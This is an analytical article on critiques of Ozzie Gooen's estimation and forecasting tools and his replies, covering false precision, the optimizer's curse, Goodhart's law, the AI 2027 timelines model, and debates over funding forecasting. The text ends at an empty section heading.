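# Criticisms of Ozzie Gooen's Quantified-Uncertainty Approach, and His Replies

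## Gooen's tools and the case for explicit estimates

Ozzie Gooen builds software for writing down estimates together with their uncertainty. He released his first tool, a web spreadsheet called Guesstimate, at the end of 2015, and in 2019 he founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that works on forecasting and estimation. QURI's main audience has been effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in EA accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They have to choose between projects whose results may not be visible for decades, such as research on the risks from advanced AI and preparation for pandemics. Gooen thinks they should put numbers on such choices anyway, as ranges and probabilities that other people can check. Critics reply that the numbers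 are misleading, or that hardly anyone uses them.

### The tools

Guesstimate is for Fermi estimates, which are rough figures that a person reaches by splitting a hard question into factors and guessing each one. The traditional example is estimating how many piano tuners work in a city, and Guesstimate's documentation works through it for Boston. The user gives each cell a name and a value, and links cells with formulas as in Excel. Unlike an Excel cell, a Guesstimate cell can hold a range. Someone who doubts that Boston has exactly 100,000 pianos can type 85,000 to 150,000, and the answer will reflect that uncertainty. By convention the range is a 90% interval, meaning that the estimator gives it a 90% chance of containing the true value.

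Squiggle does the same job in code. Gooen introduced it in 2020 as a small programming language, and QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)* gives its purpose as "expressing distributions and functions that return distributions". The functions distinguish it from Guesstimate, and Gooen told an audience that August, "The future is functions, not distributions." A single distribution might estimate how many people an epidemic will kill by December, while a function can return an estimate for any month and country the user enters.

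In 2023, QURI launched Squiggle Hub, a website where users write, run and share Squiggle models. In *Announcing Squiggle Hub*, QURI compared it to a more powerful but less visual Guesstimate. Squiggle AI followed in January 2025. Users type a question in ordinary English, and a language model writes the Squiggle code, runs it and fixes errors until it works.

Metaforecast was a search engine for other people's predictions. *Introducing Metaforecast* (Sempere and Gooen, 2021) described an app that collected forecasts from more than ten platforms and showed the current probabilities on every question matching a user's search. Nuño Sempere, a researcher at QURI, led the project. Metaforecast no longer works, and QURI has stopped developing software, although Gooen promised in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* to keep Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub running.

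### A model with two inputs

Suppose a charity runs an online course to draw people into a neglected field of research, and wants to know how many of them will change career because of it. The charity guesses that 100 to 1,000 people will finish the course, and that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of those will switch. Both guesses are 90% intervals. In Squiggle the model takes three lines:

```
finishers = 100 to 1000
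share_who_switch = 0.01 to 0.1
career_changes = finishers * share_who_switch
```

Each range can be treated as a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that must be positive and that people estimate to within some factor. The median of the first range is then about 316, because 316 is roughly 3.2 times the bottom of the range and the top is roughly 3.2 times 316. The median of the second is 0.0316.

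Guesstimate combines the two ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program multiplies two inputs by drawing many random values of each and multiplying them in pairs. It uses 5,000 samples for each uncertain expression and records the spread of the results. If the two inputs are independent and lognormal, the exact answer can also be calculated by hand, and the simulation will come close to it. The median is 10 career changes, the 90% interval runs from about 2 to 51, and the mean is about 16. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends would give a wider range, from 1 to 100.

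So the interval is much narrower than 1 to 100. The product falls as low as 1 only when both guesses are near the bottom of their ranges, which is rare if the inputs are independent. The chance that both fall below their low ends is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Far more often, a low draw on one input comes with a middling or high draw on the other, and the errors partly cancel.

The difference can be calculated exactly with logarithms. Multiplying quantities adds their logarithms, and the spreads of independent quantities add as the square root of the sum of their squares. Each input spans one factor of ten, so the product spans √2, or about 1.41, factors of ten. That is a ratio of 26 between top and bottom, compared with 100 from multiplying the endpoints. The range 1 to 100 is a 98% interval, which is wider than intended. The gap grows with the number of inputs. With four such ranges, multiplying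 endpoints gives a ratio of 10,000, while the simulation gives 100.

The mean exceeds the median because the distribution has a long right-hand tail. The interval extends from 8 below the median of 10 to 41 above it, so high draws raise the average much more than low draws reduce it. A lognormal with median *m* and log-scale standard deviation σ has mean *m* × exp(σ²/2). Here σ is 0.99, so the mean is 16.3.

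The difference between the median and the mean can decide whether a course gets a grant. Suppose the course costs $130,000 and a funder values each career change at $10,000. The course then produces $100,000 of value at the median, which is less than it costs, but $163,000 at the mean. A funder who wants to maximise expected value, as many in EA do, should use the mean and fund the course, knowing there is about a 60% chance that it will produce less value than it costs. A single best guess of "about ten people" would leave out both the higher mean and that risk.

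These results assume that the size of the course and the share of people who switch are independent. If the two were perfectly correlated, perhaps because both depended on the quality of the teaching, 1 to 100 would be the correct 90% interval after all, and the mean would rise to about 27. If bigger courses attracted less committed students, the interval would be narrower than 2 to 51. The software can't determine how the two quantities are related, so the person who writes the model has to know or guess.

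### The argument

Gooen has made his case in pieces, across interviews, talks and posts. Put together as premises it goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: People who decide under uncertainty already rely on estimates, most of them unstated.

Premise 2: Once somebody writes an estimate out, other people can inspect it, compare it with rival estimates and correct it.

Premise 3: Software, and increasingly AI, makes it cheap to write estimates out.

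Conclusion: Decision-makers should write out many more of their estimates, and it is worth building tools that help them.

Gooen mostly takes the premise about unstated estimates for granted. He comes closest to arguing for it in an interview for Online Journalism Blog's *A new data journalism tool* (2016), where he complained that the media treat information as either "completely true" or "not worth touching". He wanted a gradient instead, with some doubt attached to the established facts and some discussion of the shaky ones. "The solution to uncertainty isn't to give up or ignore it," he said, but to understand and reduce it. He also described his ambition as an engineer's. Engineers optimise the systems they build, and he wanted to optimise business, political and personal decisions in the same way. He thought the main obstacle was that these decisions involve much more uncertainty.

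On a weak reading of the premise, a funder who picks the online course over a scholarship scheme has ranked the two, even without giving a number, which is hard to deny. It is much less clear that, as a stronger reading requires, the funder already has an estimate in mind that Guesstimate merely records. Perhaps the funder trusts the person who runs the course, or saw a similar one do well. The explicit model is then something new, and it has to be better than the judgement it replaces. Gooen's argument can survive on the weaker reading, but it then depends almost entirely on the other two premises.

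He has much more to say about inspection and correction. His example in the interview was a newspaper claim that loading one web page uses as much electricity as boiling a kettle, which spread widely before other people refuted it with their own models. Gooen suggested that if the claim had been made with Guesstimate, readers might have seen how uncertain the figure was, and could have copied the model and changed it straight away. The mechanism is modest and quite believable, since a sceptic who is shown the model's inputs, rather than just a bare number, can point to the one they doubt.

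In his 2024 post *Scorable Functions*, Gooen took the idea further by proposing that forecasters submit small programs to forecasting platforms instead of single probabilities. For example, a forecaster might think in January that an event has a 90% chance of happening during 2024, and want that figure to fall to 10% by December if it hasn't happened. At present the forecaster has to update the forecast by hand each week or write a bot to do it, and either way readers see only separate numbers. If the forecaster submits the function itself, readers can see the whole planned path, check the reasoning in the code and reuse the function inside a larger model. The platform can also score the function, for instance with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the event never happens, a December forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.81, and a forecast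 of 10% gets 0.01.

Scoring is a far stronger form of correction than criticism from a sceptical reader, but it needs an outcome, and many of the questions that matter most to QURI's audience don't have one. One example in *Scorable Functions* is the value of every project that Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, has supported, as judged by someone who had spent 1,000 hours reflecting on it. Nobody will ever observe that figure. A panel of judges could stand in for it, but the score would then measure how well the forecaster predicts the panel. For cost-effectiveness models of long-term projects, which estimate how much good a project does per unit of money, correction mostly means that other people read the model and argue with it.

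Gooen proposes relative value functions to address a technical problem with comparing projects. The usual method scores every project in one common unit, such as years of healthy life. Suppose somebody thinks that a dollar buys between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life. Five dollars then buys between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Anyone who sees only those two ranges, and treats them as independent, will conclude that one dollar has a better than one-in-three chance of being worth more than five. This is wrong because both ranges depend on the same unknown, the health value of a dollar. A relative value function takes any two items and returns the range for their ratio, so the shared unknown cancels and five dollars comes out at about five times one dollar. The gain could be considerable, since funders often choose between similar projects that share their largest uncertainties. However, somebody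 has to write code that keeps track of what is shared.

Before Guesstimate, Monte Carlo simulation mostly meant statistical programming or an expensive Excel add-on such as Oracle's Crystal Ball. By its own description, Guesstimate gives a new user a running model within 30 seconds, but Crystal Ball is better for more rigorous analysis. Squiggle takes more effort because users have to write code. In *Scorable Functions*, Gooen replied that only some members of a forecasting team need to program, that the effort falls after the first few models, and that AI was already helping people write Squiggle.

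Gooen reported that Squiggle AI cut the time he needed to build a model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes, at a cost of well under a dollar a run. He also told users not to trust its default ranges or its key assumptions. The language model often produced overconfident estimates, it left out important considerations, and separate runs on the same question could produce very different results.

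He has since become less enthusiastic about scorable functions. As language models improved, he came to expect that people would ask one for a forecast when they needed it, and that scoring the model would then matter more than scoring any function it wrote. If he is right, estimates will keep getting easier to produce, and there will be less reason to keep a shared library of functions.

The main objections to Gooen's programme challenge different parts of this argument. The charge of false precision, which means stating a number or range more exactly than the evidence allows, challenges the claim in Premise 2 that other people can inspect a written estimate. A reader who sees "2 to 51 career changes" learns what the charity believes about two inputs, but not whether those were the right two. The neatness of the range may also discourage readers from asking.

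Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops measuring what people wanted it to. Critics invoke it against the rest of Premise 2, the part about comparing and correcting. Once a funder ranks projects by their estimates, the projects at the top will tend to be those whose estimates were too high, and applicants will learn which inputs to inflate.

Limited uptake counts against Premise 3, or at least against the hope Gooen bases on it. A public model in Guesstimate is free, and Squiggle AI will draft one in a few minutes. If most decision-makers still don't make explicit estimates, price and time were probably not the main obstacles.

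## False precision and Goodhart effects in quantified estimates

Critics who accuse an estimate of false precision can mean different things. The inputs may be guesses, or the formula that combines them may be wrong. The headline average may not measure what the funder wants to know. Or a project may rank first only because its estimate contains a chance error in its favor. Giving ranges helps with only some of these problems.

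### Invented inputs

A range can be as unfounded as a point estimate. If nobody has counted career changes after similar courses, the charity that expects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of its students to change career has made up both numbers, and the range shows only how confident one person feels. The range deserves trust if that person's earlier 90% intervals contained the true value about nine times in ten, but few people who write cost-effectiveness models have such a record.

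Lewis (2023) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that forecasters should state their exact estimate and add how far it is likely to move. For example, a forecaster might say 0.37 and add that an hour's thought could change it by a factor of two. Lewis prefers this to the common response of being deliberately vague, because "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" throws information away. Adding the likely movement helps keep readers from taking the second decimal place too seriously. But the forecaster has to guess that movement too, so it doesn't help much when the original estimate had no basis.

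Gooen comes closest to answering this objection in *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* (2024), a post on models written by AI. He says that quantifying uncertainty is difficult but essential, and offers one way to tell whether a model has helped. If an unaided guess has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, and the model gives a mean of 46 and a standard deviation of 15, the narrower spread suggests that the model may be more accurate, provided its treatment of uncertainty is calibrated.

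A model gives a narrower range when its author forgets a source of doubt. Gooen suggests filtering machine-written models by comparing the width of their ranges, but a filter that favours narrow ranges would also favour models that omit sources of doubt, unless something else checks their calibration. He wants to test accuracy on questions with clear answers, and admits it is less clear how the results would carry over to questions without them.

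### Wrong structure

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model, such as whether its inputs are correlated. Running the online-course model with five million samples instead of 5,000 would make the ends of its interval more stable, but the interval would still be about 2 to 51. Fully correlated inputs would widen it to 1 to 100.

Leaving out a factor causes a similar problem. If half the students who switched would have done so without the course, the charity should halve every figure in the interval, but estimating the two existing inputs more carefully would not reveal this.

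GiveWell, which recommends charities largely on the basis of cost-effectiveness models, accepts the point about its own work. Its researchers can't find out whether they modelled a programme the right way by making an input more cautious. They don't expect Monte Carlo simulation to reveal this either, because the resulting distribution covers only the uncertainties someone entered. Instead, they look outside the model, at expert opinion and the track record of the organisation running the programme.

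Gooen relies more on opening the model to others. His 2024 post recommends clear documentation, disclosure of questionable assumptions and review by trusted outsiders, and it proposes letting users change a model's logic as well as its inputs. He also warns that people can cherry-pick the models they show, so readers need to know about the modelling process and its author. These measures help with a missing factor only if a reader thinks of it, and Gooen has no direct answer for factors that no reader thinks of.

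### Misleading ratios

Cost-effectiveness is a ratio, and the average of a ratio can badly mislead. Suppose a project produces 100 units of benefit and costs either $10 or $1,000, with equal probability. It yields 10 units per dollar if it is cheap and 0.1 if it is expensive, so the average is 5.05 units per dollar. But the expected cost is $505, and 100 divided by 505 is about 0.2 units per dollar. If the modeller averages dollars per unit instead, the project costs $5.05 per unit, even though it also averages 5.05 units per dollar.

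The right figure depends on what the funder is committing to. A funder who spends exactly $1,000 on as many copies of the project as it will buy gets either 10,000 units or 100. The average is 5,050 units, so 5.05 per dollar is correct. A funder who promises to pay for one project whatever it costs gets 100 units for an expected $505, and should use about 0.2 per dollar. If the next-best grant yields one unit per dollar, only the funder with the fixed budget should go ahead.

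Costs that come close to zero make matters worse. If a modeller enters a cost of $1 to $10 as a normal distribution, there is about a 2% chance of a negative cost. The simulated average ratio of benefit to cost will then vary widely between runs, because a few draws near zero dominate it. A lognormal cost removes the negative values, but the funder still has to decide which average to use.

Gooen's relative value functions return ratios, and averaging ratios can produce contradictions. Project A can appear to be worth 5.05 times as much as project B, and B 5.05 times as much as A. Medians avoid this problem, but they ignore the long tails that matter to anyone maximising expected value. Gooen does not seem to have answered this objection directly.

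### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten charities are equally good, and a funder estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the funder then picks the charity with the highest one. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the funder overrates the chosen charity by 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1, on average. This error comes from selection alone, without any dishonesty or carelessness, and it grows when the funder compares more options or makes noisier estimates.

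Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote the classic statement of the problem for EA readers in 2011. He argued that donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally even when the estimates are unbiased. They should combine each one with a prior, meaning what they would have believed about such a charity before seeing the calculation. If the prior and the error are both normal, and the prior has a mean of zero, the correction is simple:

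corrected value = estimate × (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

With a prior standard deviation of 1 and an error standard deviation of 2, the multiplier is 1 / (1 + 4), or one-fifth, so an estimate of 5 shrinks to 1. Another charity's estimate of 2.5, with an error standard deviation of 1, shrinks to 1.25, so that charity now ranks higher. If every estimate had the same prior and the same error, the ranking would not change, and the funder would be wrong only about how much good the money does.

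Karnofsky also argued that past some point a higher estimate should lower a donor's opinion of a project. This is true only if the error grows fast enough with the estimate, because if the error stays the same size, the corrected value rises with the estimate. For example, when the error's standard deviation equals the estimate, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and an estimate of 10 to about 0.1. So donors who disagree about a spectacular claim may be disagreeing about how error grows with the size of a claim, and they seldom have data on that.

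GiveWell applies a correction of this kind informally, one input at a time. One trial found that deworming children raised their adult income by 10% a year. GiveWell multiplies that effect by 0.13, because no other study has replicated it and it looks implausibly large beside the modest effects on schooling. Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for critics, recommended a more formal method, in which GiveWell would put distributions on the inputs, run a simulation and rank charities by a pessimistic figure such as the 20th percentile.

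GiveWell declined to rank charities by a low percentile. Its inputs already include a penalty for weak evidence, so ranking that way would penalise the same weakness twice. It plans to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs, and to simulate some of its results. In a simplified example for bed nets in Uganda, the best guess is 18 times the value of giving people cash, the 25th percentile is 7 times and the 75th is 27 times. GiveWell's staff admit they can't prove their method is better than Haber's, since nobody observes the true values.

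Other critics think charity models need much more of this analysis. A modeller from the pharmaceutical industry rebuilt GiveWell's 2022 model with uncertain inputs and found that any of the top charities in it could come out best, except GiveDirectly, which hands out cash. The modeller made rough guesses at the input distributions, so the finding is weak evidence about any particular charity.

A smaller result from the same exercise is more persuasive. GiveWell had left indirect malaria deaths out of its model of one bed-net charity. The modeller calculated that nets would have to prevent 1.44 indirect deaths for every direct one for that charity to overtake the top-ranked one. GiveWell estimated from the research that the figure was between 0.5 and 1, and any number in that range would leave the top choice unchanged. This is a good argument for Gooen's kind of tool, which can show where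 more research would be wasted.

Gooen has not replied directly to the optimizer's curse objection. A Squiggle user can write the correction in a line or two, but has to choose a prior. For a new kind of project, that prior may be as much a guess as the estimate.

### The AI 2027 simulation

These faults all featured in a public dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The scenario came with a simulation of when AI would match the best engineers at a leading AI company on any coding task, while working much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied the main forecasts. The simulation was built the way Gooen recommends, with ranges for most inputs, Monte Carlo sampling and public code, though it is not a QURI model.

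The simulation extended a trend in "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, measured by how long a human would need. The forecast gave about 40% probability to each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) shows that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The second doubling takes 4.05 months, the third 3.65, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

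The simulation originally gave that 10% no range, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. It also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, despite visible error bars in the source data. So the wide distribution in the published charts left out uncertainty about a crucial input, and readers could not tell this from the charts.

titotal then showed how little the data could settle. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the 11 historical data points about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reached a few months. Putting a range on the 10% would not have covered this disagreement, because the second curve has a different form.

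Lifland and his co-authors accepted some of the criticism. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Corrections prompted by the two critics, plus some small ones the co-authors added, moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's inputs. The probability of such a coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Direct fixes to the errors titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

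They defended the curve and said they should have put more weight on it. They argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and that reaching infinity with finite computing power requires faster-than-exponential growth. This is a reason to expect a curve of this kind eventually, but it doesn't establish the 10% or show that the acceleration has already begun.

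Their broader defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is close to Gooen's own case for explicit estimates. It is persuasive as long as readers treat the model as one input among several, as Lifland did. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that the two versions of the simulation gave medians of 2027 and 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he adjusted by hand for the possibility that the model was wrong.

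The group released a rebuilt model in December 2025, and it was still sensitive to its structure. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that the new model had 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, which was the original point of dispute. Kwa's own model, which has eight parameters and does not use time horizons, predicted 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and he concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. But he based his model on the group's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would be.

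Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Swings of this size don't discredit a forecaster who published a wide distribution, but they are a good reason not to plan around the median.

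The episode partly supports Gooen's claim that written estimates invite correction. A stranger found real errors because the code was public, and the modellers fixed them. But the critique was nearly as long as the write-up it criticised, and it appeared after almost a million people had visited the website. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier, less thorough check, in which its author opened the code and set the probability of the suspicious curve to about zero, but missed many of the other problems titotal found.

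### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse occurs even when nobody games the estimates, because the errors are there before anyone ranks the options. Goodhart's law applies when people respond to the ranking and so change the errors. This also undermines the correction for the curse, which assumes that errors average zero. If applicants learn to add 3 to every estimate, they submit a project with an honest estimate of 2 as a 5, and the funder shrinks it to 1 instead of 0.4.

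Applicants can do this without lying outright. Suppose the online course costs $200,000 and the funder still values a career change at $10,000. With the original ranges, the mean is about 16 career changes, worth $163,000, and the course fails. The charity then says it is less sure how many students will switch, and widens that range from 1–10% to 0.5–20%. The median stays at 10 career changes, but the longer upper tail raises the mean to about 24, worth $240,000, and the course passes. A sceptical prior gives the funder some protection because it discounts estimates with wider ranges more heavily, but ranking by the raw mean rewards applicants for widening their ranges.

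Because Squiggle AI's answers vary between runs, an applicant can also run it ten times and submit the most flattering model. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten charities, except that the funder sees only one estimate and doesn't know it was selected. Gooen's warning about cherry-picking applies here, and so does his remedy of disclosing the modelling process, if the funder can make applicants disclose their discarded runs.

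Scoring forecasts against real outcomes makes inflation harder, but the scores can be gamed. Lewis (2023), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, calls the natural measures for comparing forecasters "extremely gameable and vulnerable to Goodhart's law". Under the Brier score, for example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 on questions where the correct probability is 60%, and 0.0475 where it is 95%. Someone who chooses the 95% questions will therefore look about five times better without being more skilled.

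For questions that will never have an observable answer, Gooen has proposed that forecasters predict what a later evaluator will conclude. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, he imagines people forecasting what a trusted evaluator will say in ten years about how much a policy added to GDP. The evaluator reads the forecasters' comments and mainly checks that their predictions were calibrated. Further research by the evaluator would be expensive, and calibrated forecasters would not expect it to move the answer up or down on average. So Gooen thinks the evaluator needs only about as much information as the forecasters had.

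The proposal saves money if the forecasters are honest, but it rewards them for matching the evaluator's verdict, and the evaluator learns about the question mostly from them. A forecaster who has bet on a large benefit gains by posting the evidence for one and withholding the rest. Gooen expects forecasters to want the evaluator to see much of their information because it would generally support their side, but that also gives them a reason to be selective. He acknowledges that the evaluator can't take calibration for granted. He doesn't discuss forecasters who try to influence the verdict, and he has given no direct answer to the Goodhart objection. An evaluator could independently investigate a random sample of questions, though this would reduce the savings.

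AI judges make the approach easier to carry out, but also easier to game. Small changes in wording can greatly change a language model's answer, a weakness that *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* calls prompt brittleness. An applicant could test many versions of a proposal on a copy of the judge and submit the one that scored highest.

Gooen's *Opinion fuzzing* proposes a partial defence, although he designed the method to measure inconsistency rather than to stop cheating. The user puts a question to several models, in perhaps 4 to 20 phrasings, asks them to answer as different people, such as an expert or a sceptic, and then studies the spread of answers. In his invented example, one model gives a 65% chance that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Across a wider sample, the answers span 50 percentage points, and asking whether the target is "achievable"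 raises them by about 12 points. After adjusting for such effects, the user settles on 55–65%. Gooen estimated that 400 short queries would cost between about 11 cents and $3.80, depending on the model.

Gooen acknowledges that if none of the models has the information needed to answer a question, their answers may cluster tightly around a wrong one, and that shared training data make their errors less independent than they look. If the errors were independent, averaging 400 answers would cut the typical error to 5% of a single answer's. If any two answers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would cut it only to 71%, and another thousand queries would barely reduce it further.

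Sampling widely across models should protect against an applicant who tunes a proposal to one model's quirks, but it offers less protection against writing that appeals to all of them. Gooen tested an early version of his tool by asking whether the US had at least a 10% chance of losing its democracy status in a published index by 2030. Showing the models a particular article changed many of their answers, and critical comments on the article didn't seem to sway them much. This was one informal test, and the article may have deserved its influence, but a grant applicant who can write a similarly persuasive article could sway many models at once.

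## Whether forecasting infrastructure improves decisions

An honest, well-calibrated estimate does no good if nobody acts differently after reading it. Critics have made this point mostly about forecasting infrastructure, meaning the platforms, software and institutions through which people make, combine and use forecasts. QURI built some of this infrastructure, and its estimation tools face the same problem.

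People in this debate tend to mix up three claims: that forecasts are inaccurate, that decision-makers don't use them, and that forecasting is a poor use of grants. These are separate problems, because decision-makers may ignore an accurate forecast or use one that costs more than it is worth. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, worry much less about human extinction than most people in EA do. In 2024, one critic complained that this didn't seem to have changed how EA spends its money. EA may ignore forecasts, or its funders may have read these ones and thought they were wrong.

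### Gooen and Vaniver

In 2019 Gooen discussed his plans in public with Vaniver, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong. Vaniver's main doubt was about adoption. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, are fairly easy to run, yet organisations had mostly not taken them up, and he didn't think a shortage of software engineers was the reason. He said that LessWrong's staff, for example, could forecast how many posts the site would publish, and better tools might improve the forecast, but nobody could judge the site's quality from the number of posts.

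Gooen himself offered evidence for this view. Companies could hire superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project, which grew out of research on forecasting tournaments. Gooen said some found the service useful, but many received a figure like 87% and had no way to connect it to their other plans.

Vaniver imagined the customer as an oil company worried about politics in Ghana. Suppose a well there earns $20 million if the country stays calm and loses $100 million if it doesn't. Drilling breaks even when the chance of calm is 100/120, or about 83%. At a forecast of 87%, the expected profit is $4.4 million, while at 80% the expected loss is $4 million. So the company can use the forecast only if it has worked out its break-even probability. It gains nothing from a correction from 57% to 53%, because it wouldn't drill in either case.

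This is a decent argument for the other half of Gooen's programme, since Guesstimate is a tool for working out figures like the 83%. But Vaniver doubted that better software would be enough. He said executives often consult the forecasters, hear 87% and still decide by personal judgement. He thought organisations might need a very different structure before forecasts could drive their decisions. Gooen answered that some organisations use numbers far more systematically than others, and pointed to GiveWell, whose recommendations can change when an estimate in its model changes.

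Vaniver also argued that if forecasting were easy to make useful, the crude early versions would have caught on. Gooen answered that the early attempts were small. By his estimate, PredictionBook, a site for recording personal predictions, took one or two years of engineering work, and the forecasting platform Metaculus took three to five. He agreed that he would give up if one or two top programming teams had tried his ideas creatively and failed. This is a fair answer about the software, but it doesn't address customers who wouldn't know what to do with a better product. Gooen did accept that no application would work if people hated using the tools.

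Vaniver ended up more hopeful about EA than about business. A few people in EA direct a lot of money and already like numbers, so a tool that made them slightly better at directing that money might pay for itself.

Raemon, another LessWrong contributor, listened to the conversation and objected to the scale of Gooen's vision of whole ecosystems built on forecasting. The parts that already worked seemed to Raemon to be small internal teams and consultancies. He argued that people's thoughts meander and don't fit neatly into database tables, and that Google Sheets is very hard to beat. He would rather see organisations hire forecasters.

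Gooen replied by sorting forecasting questions by who would want the answer. Some questions matter to only one organisation, such as whether its new initiative will beat its old one. Others come up at many organisations, but each needs its own answer, such as whether a given employee will leave within three months. A third kind is shared, such as whether hackers will break into a tool that many organisations use. Gooen was most excited by the shared questions, and he compared public forecasting to Wikipedia. A public forecast can serve thousands of readers, which lowers the cost per reader, but it is less likely to match the decision any one reader faces. Gooen said he was very uncertain and wanted to see everything tried.

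### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's programme

Tereick (2024) announced that Open Philanthropy had made forecasting an official area for grants, with two full-time staff. In the comments, Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that EA overrated forecasting as a cause, although the rest of the world underrated it. He used "forecasting" to mean prediction platforms and tournaments on which many people each spend a little time on a question.

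Lifland thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. The platforms it had funded, Metaculus and INFER, seemed to him "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar". They might have had private influence, but he doubted it was enough to make up the difference. He favored the AI safety grants partly because he thought AI might become superintelligent soon, with about a 15% chance by 2027.

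Lifland also questioned how far forecasting skill carries over. A grantmaker who decides whether to fund an organisation is forecasting how the grant will turn out, and he guessed that superforecasters would do significantly worse at this than grantmakers. This is a narrow claim about accuracy. Someone could accept it and still want superforecasters for short-term geopolitical questions, where they have a record.

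Gooen replied that he generally agreed with Lifland but was more optimistic. He was also unsure about many existing grants, and wrote that the median project "doesn't seem great". He wanted funders to pick out the best work and build the field around it. He accepted that this had a decent chance of failing, but thought it might produce a much more exciting field in three to ten years. He thought it unfair to compare forecasting with AI safety, because AI safety had had longer to mature. Lifland answered that he had been comparing past grants in both fields, and that AI safety had also received very little effort until the mid-to-late 2010s.

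Gooen also thought forecasting was too narrow a target. He preferred "epistemic infrastructure", his term for any shared tool or institution that helps people form accurate beliefs. He could see a case for starting with forecasting, though, because the alternatives were more speculative. If he had $50 million to give away, he would first spend a lot of it on research into what to fund. Lifland thought funders would learn more by trying things. Gooen partly agreed, but he didn't expect experiments over the next few years to settle whether, say, brain-computer interfaces were more promising than forecasting.

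The two also disagreed about what counts as useful. Gooen said that forecasts from Metaculus, the prediction market Manifold and the forecasting group Samotsvety had been valuable for EA decisions, and that he relied heavily on prediction markets himself. Lifland said he would love this to be true and asked for a compelling analysis. Gooen replied that forecasting is like accounting, which "rarely leads to a clear and large decision" but steers an organisation in better directions. He also took it as a good sign that Open Philanthropy kept paying for forecasts on its own questions. In the same comment he called at least 95% of Manifold, and a lot of Metaculus, "not useful at all".

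The analogy is partly right, because nobody judges an accounts department by how many dramatic decisions it has caused. But a company that stopped keeping accounts would soon have trouble with its bank and the tax authorities, and it is much less obvious what would go wrong at an EA organisation that stopped reading Metaculus. Companies also pay for their own accountants, so the analogy doesn't help answer Lifland's question, which was whether a charitable funder should pay for forecasts.

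Gooen then suggested that it could make sense for EA to put roughly 5 to 30% of its resources into forecasting, evaluation and similar work as internal research for the movement. Perhaps a fifth of that, or 1 to 6% of the total, would go to research and development on the new tools and methods that interested him most. When Lifland asked whether the 30% included research on AI strategy, Gooen said it did, which makes the figure less radical than it sounds.

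If a movement spends 1% of its money on improving decisions, the other 99% has to do about 1% more good for the spending to break even (1/0.99 is about 1.01). If it spends 6%, the required improvement is 6.4%, and at 30% it is 43%. This rough calculation assumes that the diverted money would otherwise have done as much good as the average grant. A 1% improvement seems easy to believe, though nobody in the thread measured one, and a 43% improvement would need strong evidence.

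Tereick similarly argued that forecasting had taken only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending and didn't need to become a huge industry to justify that. He admitted that judgmental forecasting, in which people assign probabilities by judgment and are scored later, had done less well than one might have expected ten years earlier.

Other commenters asked why, if the forecasts were any good, companies weren't paying for them. One reply was that an executive whose bad predictions come to light bears all of the embarrassment, while a good prediction mostly benefits the shareholders. If so, demand could be weak even if the forecasts are accurate, which suggests that making them more accurate won't create demand.

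Gooen and Lifland continued the argument on a podcast that March, *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?* (2024). They agreed that people in EA used "forecasting" to mean different things, which explained some of the disagreement about its importance. Afterwards Lifland said two of his own arguments were weak. He had used short AI timelines as an argument against forecasting in general, but he now thought they counted mainly against forecasting subjects other than AI. Forecasts about AI would have less time to be useful, but they would also draw on more information and be made closer to the most important decisions. He had also compared forecasting with waiting to see what happens. He came to think that thinking hard about the future was valuable because it helps people interpret events when they happen.

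### Abramovitch's case against funding

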